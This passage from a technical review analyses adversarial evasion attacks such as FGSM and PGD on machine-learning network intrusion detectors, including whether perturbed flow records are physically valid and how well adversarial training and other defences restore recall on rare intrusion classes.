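FGSM chooses a direction for each feature separately, but the features of a flow record depend on one another. The tool that turns packets into flow records computes totals, averages and extremes from the same packets, so changing one usually requires changing others. A perturbed record can therefore describe a flow that no set of packets would produce.

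In a flow where every packet is 60 bytes long, the minimum, mean and maximum packet lengths are all 60 bytes. If the developers scale each of these features from 0 to 1 over a range of 1,500 bytes, FGSM at ε = 0.01 moves each one by 15 bytes. If it raises the mean and lowers the maximum, the new record has a mean of 75 bytes and a maximum of 45. Of the eight ways to move the three values up or down, four put them in an impossible order.

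Features can contradict each other even when they move in the same direction. In the same flow, the standard deviation and variance of packet length are both 0. If the largest standard deviation in the data is 500, the largest variance is 250,000. Raising both scaled features by 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 50 and a variance of 25,000, but a standard deviation of 50 requires a variance of 2,500.

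Categorical features cause a third problem because FGSM can give them values that no real record has. Developers usually encode the protocol as several yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is 1. At ε = 0.1, FGSM can produce a record with 0.9 for TCP and 0.1 for UDP.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (2020), Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues checked perturbed NSL-KDD records for faults like these and found that a large proportion were invalid. FGSM at ε = 0.1 reduced recall from 75.1% to 24.9%, but every record it produced had fractional values in yes-or-no features, belonged partly to several categories and had at least one value outside its possible range. In one record, 110% of recent connections went to the same service. JSMA changed only about two features per record but left fractional values in two-thirds of its records.

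Clipping and rounding easily remove some of these faults. At ε = 0.1, rounding returns every yes-or-no feature to its original value, and the remaining changes may no longer fool the detector. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) rounded the yes-or-no features before checking whether perturbed NSL-KDD intrusions were valid. Up to 80.3% of the records were still invalid, depending on the attack method. Discarding them reduced what the paper calls attack severity by 52% to 99.8% for most methods.

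Those reductions probably overstate the protection, because an attacker who knew the rules could look for a different change. However, the published filter checks protocols, services and flags but not whether byte counts, durations and rates agree, so some of the records it keeps may also be impossible.

### Eight checks on denial-of-service records

Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, counted how many successful evasions contained a contradiction. They tested a fully connected binary detector with three hidden layers on 4,937 denial-of-service records from UNSW-NB15. With an alarm threshold of 0.30, the detector caught 4,788 of these records before any perturbation, a recall of 97.0%. Of its 49 inputs, 24 describe timing, such as the gaps between packets, and 25 describe volume, such as byte totals and packet lengths.

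At ε = 0.1 on features scaled by their range, FGSM hid 72.41% of the detected records when it could change only volume features, 61.45% with only timing features, and 60.78% with both.

The researchers then converted the perturbed records back to their original units and applied eight checks:

- Two fields that both store the total number of bytes must agree. The same applies to the two fields for forward bytes and the two for backward bytes, which makes three checks.
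- The variance of packet length must equal the square of its standard deviation.
- The mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum, both for the whole flow and for its forward packets. These are two checks.
- If the original flow had backward packets, their lengths must follow the same order. If it had none, 13 features that describe the backward direction must stay at zero. Only one of these last two checks applies to any given record.

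All 4,937 original records passed. The tolerance is tight enough that a flow of less than about 100,000 bytes fails if two totals differ by even one byte.

The published counts allow a recount of recall that includes only the evasions that broke no check. The recall figures below are calculated from those counts, and assume that the 149 intrusions missed at the start stay missed:

| Features changed | Method | Evasions | Evasions that broke no check | Recall, counting all evasions | Recall, counting only those that broke no check |
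|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | FGSM | 3,467 | 45 | 26.8% | 96.1% |
| Timing | FGSM | 2,942 | 2,884 | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| Both | FGSM | 2,910 | 43 | 38.0% | 96.1% |
| Volume | PGD | 3,895 | 1 | 18.1% | 97.0% |
| Timing | PGD | 2,872 | 1,254 | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Both | PGD | 3,871 | 6 | 18.6% | 96.9% |

Records with inconsistent values account for almost all of the recall lost for volume features, but almost none of the recall lost for timing features under FGSM. However, only one of the checks involves timing features, the rule about flows without backward packets. No rule says, for example, that the average gap between packets can't exceed the longest gap. The contrast between 96% and 39% therefore depends partly on which relationships the researchers chose to check.

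That one rule also accounts for the difference between FGSM and PGD on timing features. PGD broke it on 1,711 of the detected records and FGSM on only 141, although both start from the same gradient. These features begin at zero, the bottom of their range. FGSM's single step may have pushed them below zero, where clipping would cancel the change, while PGD recomputed the gradient and later pushed some of them upward.

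An attacker who can change both groups of features could leave the volume features alone and use only the timing changes, which hid 2,884 records without breaking a check. The 96.1% for both groups therefore doesn't show that the detector is safe from this attacker. If the attacker made the best choice for each record, recall would be at most 38.6%. The recount measures how often FGSM happened to produce a consistent record, and an attack designed to produce consistent records might find many more.

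### What the checks can't establish

A record that passes may still have contradictions that the list doesn't cover, such as a byte total that isn't a whole number. Even a fully consistent record might need replies that the victim's machine would never send, or describe traffic too light to deny anyone service. Espindola and colleagues similarly argue that to claim a whole detection system is vulnerable, researchers also need evidence that modified traffic can produce the record and still do its damage.

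For comparison, they checked records extracted from packets that had already been modified, and every one passed. This was expected, because the extraction tool computes the related features from the same packets, but it suggests that the checks don't reject consistent records by mistake.

They also looked at correlations between features. In the original data, 219 pairs of features had an absolute correlation of at least 0.5. None of these reversed sign in the records from modified packets, whereas FGSM on timing features reversed 66. The paper doesn't report how many of the records from modified packets evaded the detector, so the comparison doesn't show how well an attack on real traffic would work.

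### Why a larger limit hid fewer records

When FGSM could change both groups of features, it hid fewer records once ε exceeded 0.05. Espindola and colleagues used a version that divides ε into 30 equal steps and looks for the smallest one that works, so with a limit of 0.1, the attack could still have used any change that worked within a limit of 0.05. Overshooting therefore seems unlikely to explain the drop, though it could in ordinary FGSM, which always takes the full step.

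A possible cause is that the search steps grew with ε. The search tries changes in multiples of about 0.0017 at ε = 0.05 and about 0.0033 at ε = 0.1, so the wider search skips every other change that the narrower one tries. Suppose the detector labels a record benign only for changes between 0.0045 and 0.0055. The narrower search succeeds at 0.005, but the wider one goes from 0.0033 to 0.0067 and misses that range.

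If the search keeps the direction of the first gradient and stops at the first success, the larger limit can fail to hide a record that the smaller limit hid only by skipping over the change that worked. The paper doesn't list the change that hid each record, so this is a hypothesis. Repeating the test at ε = 0.1 with 60 steps would show whether it is correct.

FGSM also missed workable changes. It hid 72.41% of the detected records when it could change only volume features. Allowing it to change timing as well should not have lowered that rate, but the rate fell to 60.78% because FGSM moves every feature it is allowed to move, whether or not that helps.

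### Masks and recalculated features

Masks like the one Mohammadian and colleagues used can make perturbed records more plausible. But a mask alone can also create new contradictions, such as a flow whose byte total rises while its average packet length stays fixed. A better version also recalculates the features that depend on the changed ones.

*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides 76 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 into three groups. FGSM could change five features: the packet counts and byte totals in each direction, and the duration. Eight others, such as packets per second and average packet size, were recalculated from these five. The remaining 63 stayed fixed.

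These constraints made FGSM much less effective and cut the effect of a many-step version by more than half. But constrained FGSM still worked on some intrusions. At the largest perturbation sizes, up to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, the detector missed about 40% of intrusions. Its accuracy was still about 85% because 62% of the test records were benign.

The remedy is only partial. Suppose a flow has ten forward packets of 60 bytes each, and FGSM raises the forward byte total from 600 to 700. The recalculated mean is 70 bytes, but the maximum packet length is a fixed feature and stays at 60, so the mean again exceeds the maximum. The changeable features also include the packets and bytes that the victim sends back, which an intruder can influence but not fully control.

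Recalculation can also make FGSM move in the wrong direction. Consider an invented detector whose raw output contains 0.5 × duration + 0.2 × packet rate, and a flow of 100 packets over 5 seconds, or 20 packets per second. An attacker who looks only at the duration's own weight will shorten the flow to lower the output. But a duration of 4 seconds raises the rate to 25, and the output goes up by 0.5. To get the direction right, the attacker has to include the effect of duration on the rate:

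0.5 + 0.2 × (−100 / 5²) = −0.3

The combined gradient is negative, so the attacker should lengthen the flow. At 6 seconds, the output falls by about 0.17. Zhang and colleagues describe applying FGSM using the gradients of the five changeable features, with the recalculation done afterwards. Some of the lost effectiveness may therefore come from changing features in the wrong direction.

Another of their results suggests that constrained FGSM was far from the strongest possible attack. When they applied a universal perturbation, a single set of changes used on every record, the detector missed about 90% of intrusions. They present this attack as obeying the same constraints, but their printed algorithm includes only the mask and no recalculation step. If the attack did obey them, the 40% missed under FGSM greatly understates what a constrained attacker could do.

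Zaro tested recalculation more directly, by running the same attacks with and without it. Eight identities, such as bytes per second = total bytes / duration, held for every original record in the test set. After perturbation, between 74% and 93% of records broke an identity, averaged over the eight. Zaro then recalculated the dependent features after every step and repeated the attacks:

| Detector | Worst recall at ε up to 0.2: original | With recalculation | Recall under a query-based search at ε = 0.5: original | With recalculation |
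|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 94.3% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

The transformer is a small version of the design behind large language models, and the query-based search uses the detector's scores instead of its gradients. Recalculation made the attacks slightly weaker on one neural network and slightly stronger on the other, but none of the differences at ε = 0.5 was statistically significant. Most of the evasions in these tests evidently didn't depend on the contradictions.

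Zaro's result seems to conflict with the large loss of effectiveness that Zhang and colleagues found. However, their constrained attack could also change far fewer features, while Zaro's attacks could change the same 42 features in both versions. The mask may therefore have weakened Zhang and colleagues' attack more than the recalculation did. Zaro's result is also a reason to doubt that Espindola and colleagues' 96% is the recall that would remain if an attacker repaired the records, since a contradiction between two copies of a byte total may have little to do with why the detector was fooled.

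Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) take a similar approach in *CPAD*, changing only the most influential permitted features and then adjusting the record to meet a set of constraints. They report that the resulting records of password guessing, floods and botnet traffic evade a neural detector. But as Zaro acknowledges, no list of constraints guarantees that a matching sequence of packets exists. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) also recalculates dependent features, and describes its test only as a feature-space stress test.

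### What a feature-space evasion establishes

Because any evasive change to real traffic also changes the features, elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that feature-space tests inherently cover evasion by real traffic. They recognize that features depend on one another and that valid traffic has to preserve numerical limits and functional relationships. They disagree with Espindola and colleagues about what a successful feature-space evasion proves.

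The argument is valid in one direction. If no change within ε can fool a detector, no real traffic within ε can fool it either, because real records are a subset of all records within that limit. Zaro's exact search on the random forest comes close to this kind of result. FGSM can't rule out every change within ε, because it usually tries only one per record.

A detector fooled by a perturbed record may not be vulnerable to real traffic, because an intruder may be unable to produce that record. This also limits comparisons between detectors. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy's ranking by depth could change if it counted only records an intruder could produce. Espindola and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from modified traffic as well.

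In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) tested two common attacks on normal and denial-of-service traffic. Based on the results, they suggest that the perturbation may distort the traffic class itself. If a perturbed flood record describes a few packets per minute, a detector that labels it benign may be correct. They urge "extreme caution" about conclusions from such tests.

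This objection applies even to records that pass every consistency check. It is strongest for floods, which do harm through volume, so lowering the volume can remove the harm. It is weaker for the theft of a password or file, where the damage depends little on packet rates. According to Espindola and colleagues, the follow-up *Similarity Is Not Enough* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2026) shows that misclassified records can contain contradictory traffic features.

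In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) treats changes to standardised flow features as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as evidence that every perturbed record could be real traffic. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that replacing FGSM with an attack that doesn't use gradients doesn't make the records more realistic, because it can break the same relationships between features.

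Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, question even tests that modify recorded packets. They reviewed 316 papers and found that earlier work perturbed already collected data. An intruder normally controls only certain machines and has no access to the router that captures the packets or the software that turns them into flow records.

They also found that a very small change in what an intruder does can change the resulting features drastically. This weakens the claim that feature-space tests cover real evasion, because a real attack may change the features by far more than the ε an experimenter chose. Such a test can therefore count evasions that no intruder could achieve and miss others that would be easy.

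The same doubts apply to training detectors on perturbed records to strengthen them. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025), in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, compared a feature-space attack with changes made to traffic before feature extraction, and concluded that training on FGSM records is a questionable way to prepare a detector for such changes to traffic.

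## Whether defences restore recall on rare intrusion classes

A record's critical size is its margin divided by the sum of its absolute gradients, so a defence can raise recall by widening the margin or by making the detector's output less steep. Adversarial training, the most studied defence, is meant to do both by training the detector on perturbed records that keep their true labels. Several recent papers report that it restores accuracy under FGSM almost to its clean level, but they rarely give recall for each intrusion type.

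### Training on perturbed records

Developers repeat four steps:

1. Take a batch of training records and their true labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and perturb each record to raise its loss.
3. Hold the perturbed records fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, often together with the clean records.
4. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations for the new weights.

Mądry and colleagues' formulation, which most later work uses, is

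min over θ of E [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training.

In the three-feature example, FGSM lowered an intrusion's raw output from 0.3 to −0.1. One training step on the perturbed record, at a learning rate of 0.1, raises its output to −0.025. A second step raises it to 0.047, and the detector flags the record again. But the two steps also add about 0.1 to the detector's constant term, which moves benign records closer to the alarm threshold. Training on benign records in the same batch lowers the outputs, so the final parameters are a compromise between the two effects.

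The average in the objective weights each class by its share of the training data, as accuracy does, so an intrusion type that makes up one record in 8,000 has very little influence on the compromise. With image classifiers, Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more for rare classes than for common ones. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* reports that it can also leave rare classes less robust than ordinary training does. That can't be true at a perturbation size where the ordinary network already misclassifies every perturbed example, as Wu and colleagues' did at 8/255.

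### Resisting FGSM but not PGD

FGSM takes far less computation than PGD, which makes it attractive for adversarial training, but training on FGSM records can fail. *Fast is better than free* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, reports a failure it names "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0% partway through training, even on the training data. In a test on small photographs at ε = 8/255, *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports the same collapse after about 30 passes through the data, and after about 180 with a modified version of the method. Both times, accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same moment.

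The earlier one-feature detector shows how both can happen at once. An FGSM step of 0.3 moves the intrusion from 0.35 past the benign region, which runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so training on that record changes the detector little. PGD with steps of 0.1 moves the intrusion to 0.45, where the detector misses it, and then back and forth between 0.45 and 0.55. Training a network only on full-size FGSM steps does not push it to close such a gap. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* gives much the same explanation, that the network fits the FGSM records and its behaviour elsewhere is undefined.

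The cause of catastrophic overfitting is still disputed. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse when training on single steps of DeepFool, so it isn't specific to FGSM. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, with the perturbation acting as a trigger that the network learns to recognise. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the weights.

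As a partial remedy, developers can measure accuracy under PGD on a small batch during training and stop training if that accuracy collapses. Any test of a defended intrusion detector should include the same check, because a robust network and an overfitted one would both have high accuracy under FGSM.

### Recall by class on device traffic

Debicha, Debatty and colleagues knew of no earlier test of adversarial training on intrusion detectors when they wrote *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021). FGSM reduced the accuracy of their binary NSL-KDD detector from 99.61% to 14.13%, and PGD reduced it to 8.85%. Training on PGD records helped, but slightly reduced clean accuracy. They varied the attacker's ε separately from the training ε, which many later papers don't do, and found that the benefit faded as the attacker's ε grew. But they reported only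 accuracy. Their 25,193 test records included ten user-to-root intrusions, so losing or regaining all ten would change accuracy by 0.04 percentage points.

Gurung and colleagues report recall by class for a defended detector, their XGBoost model for NF-ToN-IoT-v2. FGSM had cut the model's accuracy to 39.4%. After they retrained it on a mixture of clean and FGSM records, its accuracy was 95.3% on clean records and 94.6% under FGSM.

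| Class | Test records | Recall before retraining, clean | Recall after retraining, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,080,385 | 98% | 96% |
| Scanning | 900,651 | 98% | 97% |
| Cross-site scripting | 734,987 | 96% | 96% |
| Distributed flood | 523,977 | 97% | 97% |
| Password guessing | 298,115 | 92% | 92% |
| Injection | 198,140 | 73% | 72% |
| Other denial of service | 196,308 | 92% | 92% |
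| Backdoor | 4,878 | 100% | 99% |
| Man-in-the-middle | 2,317 | 30% | 28% |
| Ransomware | 1,007 | 96% | 92% |

The paper doesn't state that the last column refers to perturbed records, but weighting those recalls by class size gives 94.6%, which matches the accuracy under FGSM.

After retraining, recall on the three rarest intrusion types was between one and four points below its clean level, while the six common types lost at most one point. Ransomware recall fell furthest, by four points, or about 40 records, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.001 points. Man-in-the-middle recall returned to its clean level, which was already poor. The amount of recall each type had lost before retraining is unknown.

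Most of the wrong labels would still raise an alarm. Judging from the precision and recall on benign records, the detector labelled about 0.8% of intrusions benign on clean data, and about 1.1% under FGSM after retraining. The share of benign records that set off alarms rose from roughly 2% to 4%, which added about 21,600 false alarms. The 4% was measured on perturbed benign records, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for the retrained detector on clean traffic.

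These numbers are encouraging, but the test was easy. Gurung and colleagues don't state ε, and they didn't test against PGD or a larger perturbation than the one used in training. They also describe generating the perturbed training records only once, without the fourth step above. A detector can then learn to recognise the perturbation itself. Suppose a feature is zero in nearly every flow, and FGSM, computed on a substitute network, always lowers it for intrusions and raises it for benign records. A decision tree that checks whether this feature is below zero will identify the perturbed intrusions perfectly without learning anything about intrusions. Computing fresh perturbations against the retrained detector would show whether this happened.

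### Regularisation by layer

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, add several penalties to adversarial training. One measures how much a perturbation changes the output of each hidden layer, and gives each layer an adjustable weight. They tested binary detectors on UNSW-NB15, with standardised features and ε = 0.3:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
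|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| Adversarial, with layer penalties | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% |

With two classes, a rule that gives every record the more common label is right at least half the time. The best defended detector is less accurate than that under FGSM. Nasir and colleagues report precision and recall but don't break them down by intrusion type. If the two scores refer to intrusions, the detector caught 31.6% of intrusions under FGSM and wrongly flagged about 69% of benign records.

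PGD was a relatively weak test here because it took ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so no feature could move more than 0.1 from that point. If the gradient signs stay the same, features end up about 0.09 further in the harmful direction on average, compared with 0.3 under FGSM. Training used the same PGD settings. This probably explains why both defended detectors did better under PGD than under FGSM.

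The layer weights don't seem to work as intended either. They started at 1 and finished at −19.3 and −19.1, which Nasir and colleagues interpret as stronger protection for the more vulnerable layer. But training lowers the loss, and a negative weight on a sensitivity score makes the loss fall as sensitivity rises. The final values also carry almost no information about the layers, because Adam, the training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step when its gradient keeps the same sign. About 20,600 steps at a rate of 0.001 would bring both weights to around −19.6 however sensitive the layers were. The 4.5-point gain under FGSM may come from the other penalties or from chance differences between training runs.

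### Mixed perturbations and ensembles

Some researchers train on several kinds of perturbation because they reason that training against one protects only against that one. *STS-AT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mixed FGSM, PGD and DeepFool records in changing proportions to train a detector that reads raw packet bytes from CICIDS2017 as small images. At ε = 0.15, the detector's accuracy rose from 24.4% to 97.3% under FGSM and from 63.1% to 96.8% under PGD. These tests used the same perturbation types and ε as the training.

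Clean accuracy fell 0.8 points, from 99.6% to 98.8%. Average recall fell 3.3 points, from 99.9% to 96.6%, according to the paper's tables, though its text gives 99.6% instead of 96.6%. Average recall differs from accuracy, so it is probably an unweighted average over the classes. With ten classes, a fall of 3.3 points could mean that one class lost a third of its recall. Zhu and colleagues don't report recall by class for the defended detector, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

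Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, found almost no benefit from adversarial training. They combined six models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and trained one version on PGD records at ε = 0.02. Under FGSM, that version's accuracy was 95.3%, against 95.9% for the standard ensemble, which had little accuracy to regain. Both versions had about 49% accuracy when every feature was shifted by a constant 0.05 standard deviations, a larger change than any in the training.

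The clean test appears to have contained no intrusions, so it could not measure recall on them. Adversarial training raised accuracy on this test from 98.3% to 99.3% but lowered macro F1 from 49.6% to 33.2%. Both F1 scores are what one would get if every record was benign. F1 on benign records would then be 99.1% without adversarial training and 99.7% with it. Macro F1 also averages in a zero for each intrusion label that the ensemble assigned by mistake, and one such label without adversarial training and two with it give exactly the published values. If so, adversarial training reduced the false alarm rate from 1.7% to 0.7%.

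The full *AMDS* system also tries to detect perturbed records. Its threshold was meant to flag 10% of clean records, but in one test the system flagged only 2.4% of FGSM records and 1.8% of PGD records. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.943 for detecting FGSM records. A detection rate of 2.4% at a 10% false alarm rate would limit the AUC to about 0.90, so the two results must come from different settings.

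A second layer can also increase recall simply by raising more alarms. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) send every record that their first layer labels benign to an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal traffic. The autoencoder raises an alarm if it reproduces the record badly, and it cannot remove alarms raised by the first layer. Combined with adversarial training, the system detected 99.97% of intrusions in UNSW-NB15. Since it missed so few intrusions and its accuracy on the unmodified data was 77.7%, nearly all of its errors must be false alarms, and at least 22% of benign records must have triggered one. If the recall in their main table is the unweighted average of recall on the two classes, the false alarm rate was about 52%. They give no value for ε and don't report recall by intrusion type.

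In *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection*, Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues (2026) use an autoencoder to reject suspicious records before classification. They tested on reconnaissance, shellcode and worms, and report accuracies of up to 97.9% on clean data, 84.9% under FGSM and 81.8% under PGD. The rejection threshold is set so that 0.5% of training records exceed it. If benign traffic exceeds it equally often and analysts have to review every rejection, a network with a million benign flows a day would give them 5,000 extra cases daily.

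### Lowering the alarm threshold

Lowering the threshold needs no retraining, and the false alarms it adds are easy to calculate. In an invented example, a binary detector's raw outputs are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 2. Benign records average −4.65, and a rare intrusion type averages 2. The attacker perturbs only the intrusions and lowers their outputs by 3.

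| Alarm threshold (score) | Raw output | Clean recall | Perturbed recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 30.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.27 | −1 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.12 | −2 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.047 | −3 | 99.4% | 84.1% | 20.4% |

Lowering the raw threshold by 3 exactly cancels the perturbation. On a network with a million benign flows and 100 of these intrusions a day, the detector catches 53 more intrusions but raises about 194,000 more false alarms, roughly 3,650 for each extra detection. Accuracy drops from 99.0% to 79.6%, so anyone choosing a threshold by accuracy would reject this one. If the attacker can double the perturbation's effect, recall falls back to 30.9% and the false alarms remain.

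A smaller reduction may still be worthwhile where a missed intrusion is very expensive and analysts have time to spare.

With several classes, the developer can add up the probabilities of all the intrusion labels and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. In the earlier infiltration example, the perturbation targeted at benign left the benign label with a probability of 0.507 and the two intrusion labels with a combined 0.493. A threshold of 0.4 would still catch that record. This raises recall for intrusions as a whole, but the analyst doesn't necessarily learn which intrusion it was.

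### Class weights and extra records

Raj and colleagues set each class weight to N / (C × n), where N is the number of training records, C is the number of classes and n is the number of records in the class, so every class has the same total weight.

In a binary detector that fits its data well, counting intrusion errors w times as heavily adds about ln(w) to every raw output. A weight of 20 adds 3.0, which in the example above has the same effect as the lowest threshold, including the 20.4% false alarm rate. Training on 20 copies of each intrusion has much the same effect. Neither method reduces the gradients or separates the classes better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) notes that such rebalancing often improves results on rare classes but worsens them on common ones, and that most research on it has measured only clean accuracy.

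Heavier weights also can't replace missing examples. Raj and colleagues had four or five ARP spoofing records to train on, so each one counted more than 16,000 times, but the network still had only those few examples to learn from.

Synthetic records might add some variety. Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, trained a generator on three rare classes of CICIDS2017 and used it to bring each up to 6,000 training records. F1 on web intrusions rose from 29% to 61%. Recall was 95% afterwards, but precision was only 45%, so the detector caught roughly 414 web intrusions and raised about 500 false web alerts. They don't report recall before augmentation, so it could already have been 95%, with the whole F1 gain coming from better precision.

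The test set had only seven infiltration records, so the counts can be worked out exactly. The detector caught six of the seven both before and after the generator added 5,971 synthetic records, but the number of records it wrongly labelled infiltration rose from one to three.

Basuki and Kurniasih also report that training on synthetic records made their detectors robust, but they tested this with records from the same generator. Every model failed completely on generated records before this training, and most did at least as well on them as on real records afterwards. By their own measure, the generated infiltration records were nothing like real infiltration, yet the retrained detector detected them more reliably than the real ones. They recommend FGSM or PGD for future tests.
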